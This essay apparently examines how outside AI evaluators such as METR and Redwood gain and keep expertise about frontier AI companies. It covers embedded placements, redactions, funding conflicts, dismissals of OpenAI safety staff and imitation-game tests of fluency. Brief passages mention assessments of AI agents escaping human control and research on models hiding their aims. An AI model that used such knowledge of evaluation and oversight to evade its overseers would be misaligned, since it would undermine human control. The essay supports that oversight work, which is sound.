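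Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule restricts what Apollo can publish more than what it can learn. Suppose an engineer mentions that a test for deception becomes unreliable when the model's standing instructions are long. Apollo can run the test with short and long instructions and publish the results, though it might never have thought to do so without the conversation. But if the engineer says that a manager dropped a test to save time, Apollo can't check this with an experiment and would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation.

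### Redactions, money and secrets

Evaluators' publication rights improved during 2026, though not everywhere. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. After the July placement, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, though they said they expected more transparency in future. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly question redactions without revealing what was removed. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a source said that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

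Redactions also limit who benefits from a placement. Confidential information helps the evaluator judge the company better, but a governance analyst who reads the redacted report may learn only that the evaluator was convinced.

The companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. METR, for example, has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Its staff could pass on secrets without bad faith, because they can't forget a useful technique when they work with another company. METR (2026) describes its safeguards, which include sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and limiting who knows what. Attackers stole one of METR's keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

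These safeguards limit learning. If fluency spreads by talk, an evaluator who can't discuss a placement with her own colleagues can't pass much of it on to them. Evaluators who have worked at several companies can also learn which practices all of them share and which are unique to one, something few company employees can find out. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, so it may be least free to publish some of its most unusual knowledge.

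Evaluators disagree with some companies about financial ties. METR doesn't accept payment for assessing risk, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It can afford this because of its donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

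Anthropic defended the payment by saying the work was important and urgent, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. This reasonably answers concerns about the fee, but not about the joint business, which gives Accenture a reason to want Anthropic to do well whoever pays for the evaluation. That makes Accenture's judgement suspect, but the business group may also give it useful contacts at Anthropic, which could make learning easier.

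Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to wonder whether an unfavourable report will lose it business. METR would risk losing access instead. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license independent evaluators so that they depend less on the companies' goodwill, and California has passed two laws on such organisations.

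### Seeing things as the hosts do

METR has been unusually frank about how its relationships affect its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR set itself a relatively high bar for contesting the companies' redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

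This restraint was deliberate, so METR could tell readers about it. Embedded evaluators also risk gradually adopting their hosts' assumptions, which is harder to notice. An evaluator who has heard a good engineer explain why five warnings don't matter may not ask about the sixth. Collins's theory gives a reason to expect this, because learning whom and what insiders ignore is part of becoming fluent.

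Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks, and the history of that practice gives some cause for concern. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. In his report, based on interviews with its staff, he criticised excessive deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up. The report doesn't show how much of this came from working inside the banks, since staff at headquarters can be deferential too.

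Krell mentions that bank examiners rotate, which is a common remedy for this problem. But an evaluator who moves on takes much of her fluency with her, and her replacement has to start from the beginning. Overlapping stays would help. A colleague who never works at the company could also regularly question the embedded team about things it has stopped noticing. Both would take more people, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

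### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

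The two accounts could overlap, because an employee can breach an information policy by sharing information with an evaluator. Neither side seems to have published enough to show what the three shared, with whom, or whether OpenAI had agreed to let the evaluators have it. So outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair.

They may affect what evaluators learn whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is hardly neutral, but employees who don't know exactly what they may discuss have reason to say less than the rules allow. An evaluator could then mistake a careful answer for a complete one. Companies could reduce this risk by giving both staff and evaluators a written list of what staff can discuss with evaluators.

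All three former employees later described OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing will succeed only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, responded to such criticism in general by saying that assessors get deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

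An evaluator who has to check one claim about one training run may need only the records of that run and a few people who can explain them. Someone who wants to know how OpenAI makes decisions about safety needs to meet people whose relevance nobody could have predicted. Collins became fluent through that kind of open-ended contact over a decade, and none of OpenAI's four agreements provides for it.

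### Contractors, secondments and former employees

Outside researchers can also enter a company as contractors. In 2024 a Redwood researcher became a contractor at Anthropic to get fuller access to its models for a project on how a model might hide its aims. He worked with members of the company's stress-testing team, accepted a standard duty of confidentiality and received no shares. Contractors learn by working on a real project with company staff, but those who want access again have a reason to be careful about criticising the company.

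In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed time. For example, a tester from a government institute could spend six months working on a company's evaluation team, under its direction. She would probably learn more than an observer because her mistakes would matter to her colleagues. But she shouldn't assess that team soon afterwards, since she would partly be judging her own work. A company engineer on loan to a government institute could bring it current knowledge of model training, but he would expect to return to his employer, so the institute would have to keep him away from decisions about that company. Some fields manage such conflicts. The UK's Takeover Panel, which supervises company takeovers, has long relied partly on staff seconded from banks and law firms.

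Government institutes can also hire people who have left the companies. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. People like them bring practical experience as well as fluency, and can teach colleagues who have never worked at a company. An institute that relies on them needs regular new recruits or contact with company staff to stay current.

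METR partners with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation. This lets officials who have never been inside a frontier company talk to people who have, within the limits of those people's confidentiality agreements.

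## Checking that you have the expertise, and keeping it

A placement or two years of regular conversation can make an outside researcher fluent, but she still has to check whether it has. Her own impression isn't much help. Collins and Evans observe that many people, including anti-vaccination campaigners, wrongly believe they speak a field's language and understand its experts. They propose four checks for anyone who claims interactional expertise.

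1. Could she pass an imitation game? If nobody can organise one, could she pass an imaginary game limited to technical substance? In either case, where would she fail, and would those failures undermine the work she wants to do?
2. How long has she spent in the conversation of the specialists at the centre of the field?
3. Does her idea of what counts as expertise ever exclude anybody? In particular, what would it imply about the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism?
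4. Can she tell, without anyone explaining it, which publications insiders take seriously?

The second check is the easiest to answer honestly, but the hours an analyst has spent show only that she had the opportunity to learn. She could attend a monthly meeting for five years and hear nothing but prepared talks, so she should record whom she talked to and about what, as well as the hours.

The imaginary game is the easiest to get wrong, because she has to invent the questions herself. Someone who doesn't know what practitioners ask one another will tend to imagine questions she can answer. Collins and Evans call this version "very much a second-best".

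For the fourth check, a practitioner can pick ten papers on the researcher's subject, five that his team relies on and five that it ignores, and ask her to identify the ignored ones. Someone guessing would get all five right about once in 252 tries, but would get at least four right about 10% of the time, so her reasons matter more than her score. If she rejected a paper because few people had cited it, she was still judging as an outsider. If her reason was that the method stops working on larger models, she probably learned that from people who had tried it. A second practitioner should sort the papers too, since the first one's team may not be typical of the field.

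### Expertise lite

The third check comes from Collins and Evans's worry about "interactional expertise lite", a diluted version of the concept, which people could invoke to join a technical debate without showing how they acquired the expertise.

The MMR parents are their main example. Some parents saw their child develop symptoms of autism shortly after the vaccination, but they couldn't know from this what caused the symptoms. Suppose that 600,000 children a year have the vaccine soon after their first birthday, that 1% of them are autistic, and that their parents first notice signs at a random point in the next two years. Even if the vaccine had no effect on autism, about 250 families would notice the signs within a month of the injection.

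Reading didn't solve the problem, because the parents had no contact with medical researchers and so couldn't tell a paper that specialists took seriously from one that was cranky or out of date. Collins and Evans conclude that a strong and engaging opinion about a science must never count as evidence of expertise in it.

The sociologist Brian Wynne thinks the parents were right to demand more research. Collins and Evans reply that money for research is limited and that there was no more evidence against MMR than against anything else. Wynne's position is reasonable as a political demand, because parents can have a say in what public money pays for, but that doesn't make their experience evidence about the cause.

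Collins and Evans have a similar worry about public demonstrations. They cite a train that crashed into a nuclear fuel flask without damaging it, and a plane that burst into flames although its fuel was meant to resist catching fire. They think too many viewers didn't know how to interpret what they saw. A company's video of an AI agent completing a task, or a viral clip of one failing, could mislead people in the same way.

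An outside researcher risks using the third check only against opponents. She should be able to name someone who agrees with her but whom her standard would exclude, perhaps a campaigner who has read every system card but never talked to anyone who tests models. Her standard should also exclude some insiders, such as an engineer at a frontier company who comments confidently on evaluation but knows nothing about it.

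### Setting up a game

A real imitation game tests your expertise better than any of these exercises, and a small one is practical to run. The following design adapts the published games for an outside AI researcher, though nobody seems to have tried it.

1. **Pick a narrow target.** "AI safety" is too broad. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Groups and Individuals*, explain that a varied group is easier to imitate, because many different answers sound plausible. Eliciting a model's best performance on coding tests would be narrow enough.
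2. **Have two or three practitioners write the questions together.** Six to eight questions are usual. They should ask for reasons, examples or details, because one-word answers reveal little. A question about a hypothetical situation works well, such as what the person would check first if a model's score fell by a third after a change of harness. The writers should leave out personal questions and anything that a practitioner would have to refuse to answer for confidentiality, since a refusal could look like ignorance.
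3. **Find three people to answer.** They are the researcher, a practitioner who didn't write the questions, and a control, who has read the papers but has had little contact with practitioners.
4. **Hide the identities.** A go-between puts the questions to each person and labels the answers with letters.
5. **Ask other practitioners to judge.** Each judge compares the researcher's answers with the practitioner's, and then the control's with a second practitioner's if one is available. For each pair, the judge has to say who the practitioner is, how confident they are and why. They should judge the substance and not try to work out who is lying.

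The game seems to be harder to pass when a group writes the questions. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes games at the University of Granada in which men and women pretended to be each other. When small groups played the opening round instead of individuals, the pass rate fell from 84% to 57% with male judges and from 68% to 36% with female judges. A second set of group games gave 60% and 41%. But groups also wrote the genuine answers, so better questions may not fully explain the drop. Evans and colleagues suggest that groups weed out unusual answers as well as weak questions. A researcher with a sound but unorthodox opinion could therefore do badly, which is a version of Plaisance and Kennedy's complaint that the game rewards people for sounding like everyone else.

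The control shows whether the game can detect a lack of expertise. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as its control. If judges couldn't recognise ELIZA as a machine, their failure to recognise GPT-4 would have meant little. Similarly, if judges can't tell the control from a practitioner, the questions are too easy or the judges know too little, and the researcher's success isn't evidence of expertise.

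Arsal and colleagues point out that when judges compare a practitioner's answer with a pretender's, a weak answer from the practitioner makes the pretender harder to spot. They showed judges one answer at a time instead. With this method, a judge who calls everybody a practitioner will be right about every real one, so the organiser also has to count how often judges wrongly accept a pretender.

When Collins took his first test, by email, he had no easy way of getting a machine to write his answers. As late as 2016, he called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". Now anyone can paste a question into a chatbot, and judges who know this may suspect honest answers too. In the GPT-4 study, judges mistook many real people for machines, which the paper attributes to changing assumptions about how good AI systems are.

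The people answering should therefore speak, preferably in the same room as the go-between, because on a call they could read answers from a hidden screen. Judges in a small field might recognise a voice, so the go-between should give them a transcript without names or obvious quirks of speech. Speaking also allows follow-up questions, which the emailed games did not. The question writers could prepare one follow-up for each question, and the go-between could ask everybody the same ones.

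### Scoring

Collins and colleagues score their games with a pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

"All guesses" includes verdicts of "don't know". In one set of Granada games, 82 of the male judges' verdicts were right, 49 were wrong and 72 were undecided. The difference between right and wrong, 33, is 16% of the 203 verdicts, so the pass rate is 84%, which matches the published figure. The formula also reproduces the other five Granada results to within two percentage points.

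A pass rate of 0% means that every judge spotted the pretender, and 100% means that as many were wrong as right. In Collins's first test as a physicist, no judge was right, two were wrong and seven couldn't decide, so his pass rate was 1 − (0 − 2)/9, or 122%. This is weak evidence of expertise, because two judges guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The other seven may have been undecided because Collins was excellent or because the questions were poor.

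Collins and colleagues say that undecided judges don't affect the pass rate as long as they would otherwise have split equally between right and wrong. Suppose instead that eight of 12 judges would be right and four wrong, for a pass rate of 67%. If half of each group says "don't know", four are right and two are wrong, and the pass rate rises to 83% although the answers being judged are the same. For a small game it's simpler to make every judge choose and to record doubt as a confidence rating.

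Confidence ratings need care as well. *Who are you?* (2026) reports 30 games in which an interrogator had to tell a particular person from an impersonator. Average confidence was 86% among interrogators who were right and 72% among those who were wrong, so the more confident ones were somewhat more likely to be right. But confidence averaged about 80% across all the games, and only 17 of the 30 interrogators (57%) chose correctly. A judge's written reason is usually more useful than the rating. If four judges say the researcher blamed the model when a practitioner would have suspected the harness, she knows what to ask about next.

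If 12 judges must each choose and all of them guess, 10 or more will be right about 2% of the time, and 9 or more about 7% of the time. Ten right answers is therefore a sensible threshold for concluding that the judges can tell the researcher from the practitioner.

However, having fewer than 10 judges answer correctly doesn't show that they can't tell the two sets of answers apart. If each judge really had a 70% chance of being right, which would mean a substantial difference between the sets, a panel of 12 would still have fewer than 10 correct judges about three times in four. A six-six split is compatible with judges who are right anywhere from about 25% to 75% of the time.

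Forty judges would do much better. If they were all guessing, 26 or more would be right about 4% of the time. If each had a 70% chance of being right, 26 or more would be right about 80% of the time. But few narrow subjects have 40 specialists willing to take part. The large games that Collins and colleagues ran used about 200 sets of answers, and even then they considered only differences of 10 to 15 percentage points reliable.

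A small game is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for certifying anyone. Judges can give a separate verdict on each question, with the order of the two answers shuffled each time. If 11 of 12 judges spot the researcher on one question and about half do on the others, she has probably found a gap in her knowledge. But with eight questions, there is about a 14% chance that 10 or more judges will be right on at least one by luck, so she should check with a practitioner.

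She then has to decide whether the gap matters for her work, ideally using a list of essential subjects she made before the game. If she is a governance analyst writing about incident reporting, failing a question about chip failures probably doesn't matter, but if she fails one about how staff notice an incident, she isn't ready to write the reporting rule.

### How fluency fades

If Collins and Evans are right that fluency fades without regular contact, a pass soon goes out of date. Practitioners' talk changes because their work changes. When a method fails on a new system, they may talk about it differently within weeks. An engineer who missed the conversation may still discover the failure by running the method herself, but someone who has only the language depends on others to tell her. In an interview reposted by the blog Anecdote, Collins says that immersion in specialists' talk is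 the only way to keep up with the cutting edge.

The best evidence of decay is Collins's second test, which he took after he had stopped going to most of the physicists' meetings. The specialists still rated him close to their colleagues, although his answer about the underground detector was out of date and he had marked down the specialists' own answers to that question. This suggests that people can go on sounding fluent after some of their knowledge goes out of date, and that they won't feel any less sure of themselves.

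The physicists had changed their minds about the underground detector over ten years. AI practice changes faster. For example, the cost of a nanochat training run fell by about a third in two months.

Suppose that 5% of what a fluent outsider knows about gravitational-wave physics goes out of date each year. After ten years without contact, about 60% would still be true. If 5% of what she knows about training AI models goes out of date each month, about 54% would still be true after one year. Both rates are invented, and general principles last much longer than details about current models. But if the difference in speed is anything like this, she would lose about as much in a year away from AI as in a decade away from the physicists.

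### Experts whose knowledge is out of date

People who once did the work can also fall behind, and their reputations may hide it. Collins and Evans say that even people with interactional expertise should sometimes stay out of a technical debate because their practical expertise is outdated. They give the example of Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, who contributed to Thabo Mbeki's decision on antiretroviral drugs. Collins and Evans call both men Nobel laureates, but only Mullis was one, for inventing a method of copying DNA. He shared the 1993 chemistry prize.

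The label "outdated" fits Duesberg better than it fits Mullis, because Duesberg's early reputation outlasted his standing among AIDS specialists. Mullis's method is still used worldwide, but inventing it didn't make him an expert on what causes AIDS. In Collins's terms, he was applying expertise from one field to another without enough contact with the second.

A former employee's reputation could similarly mislead officials who take advice on AI. Someone who left a frontier company in 2023 may know a lot about how such companies make decisions but very little about how they train models now. Three questions would help officials tell these two kinds of knowledge apart.

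- When did you last do this work yourself?
- Which people who do it now do you talk to, and how often?
- What have they changed your mind about in the past six months?

A former engineer who can't answer the third question may still be worth hearing, as long as everyone understands her advice describes the company as it was. Excluding her altogether, as Collins and Evans might, would waste knowledge that is still accurate, such as why managers dislike restarting an expensive training run.

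### Keeping in contact

Plaisance and Kennedy summarise Collins and Evans's account of how an outsider becomes fluent in a field. She begins by interviewing practitioners, moves on to discussion and finally has fluid conversations. Practitioners start taking her criticisms seriously, and then become interested in what she knows, because she can tell them what other people in the field are thinking.

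The signs that her expertise is decaying are mostly the same stages in reverse. Practitioners stop asking her questions and go back to explaining the basics. Her examples all come from models that nobody uses any more, and she doesn't recognise the names in a new paper that everyone is discussing. Perhaps the most serious sign is that she increasingly thinks insiders have made elementary mistakes. She may be right, but she should ask one of them before she publishes.

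She can also measure how much her expertise has faded. Before each conversation, she writes down the answers she expects to her main questions, and afterwards she counts how many she got wrong. If she was wrong about two of 12 in January and five of 12 in June, she probably needs more contact, though a single bad month could be chance.

The schedule below is a suggestion, since nobody seems to have studied how much contact is enough to maintain fluency.

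| How often | What to do | What would suggest decay |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Talk for an hour with each of three practitioners from different organisations | More wrong predictions than usual |
| After a major model release | Ask a practitioner which of her notes are now wrong | She can't guess which notes they will pick |
| Every three months | Repeat the exercise with ten new papers | She can't explain why practitioners ignore a paper |
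| Every year | Spend a week among people who do the work, then play another imitation game | New failures on questions that matter to her work |

This takes about 88 hours a year, or 11 working days, excluding the releases and the game itself and assuming the exercise takes three hours each time. That is feasible for someone with one narrow subject, but not for someone trying to stay current on training, evaluation and chip policy. The three practitioners should come from different organisations because colleagues may all be out of date about the same thing.

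If a researcher loses contact with practitioners, for example because a grant ends, she should put a date on what she says about current practice and pass new technical questions to someone who still talks to them. She can go on writing about the period she knew well.
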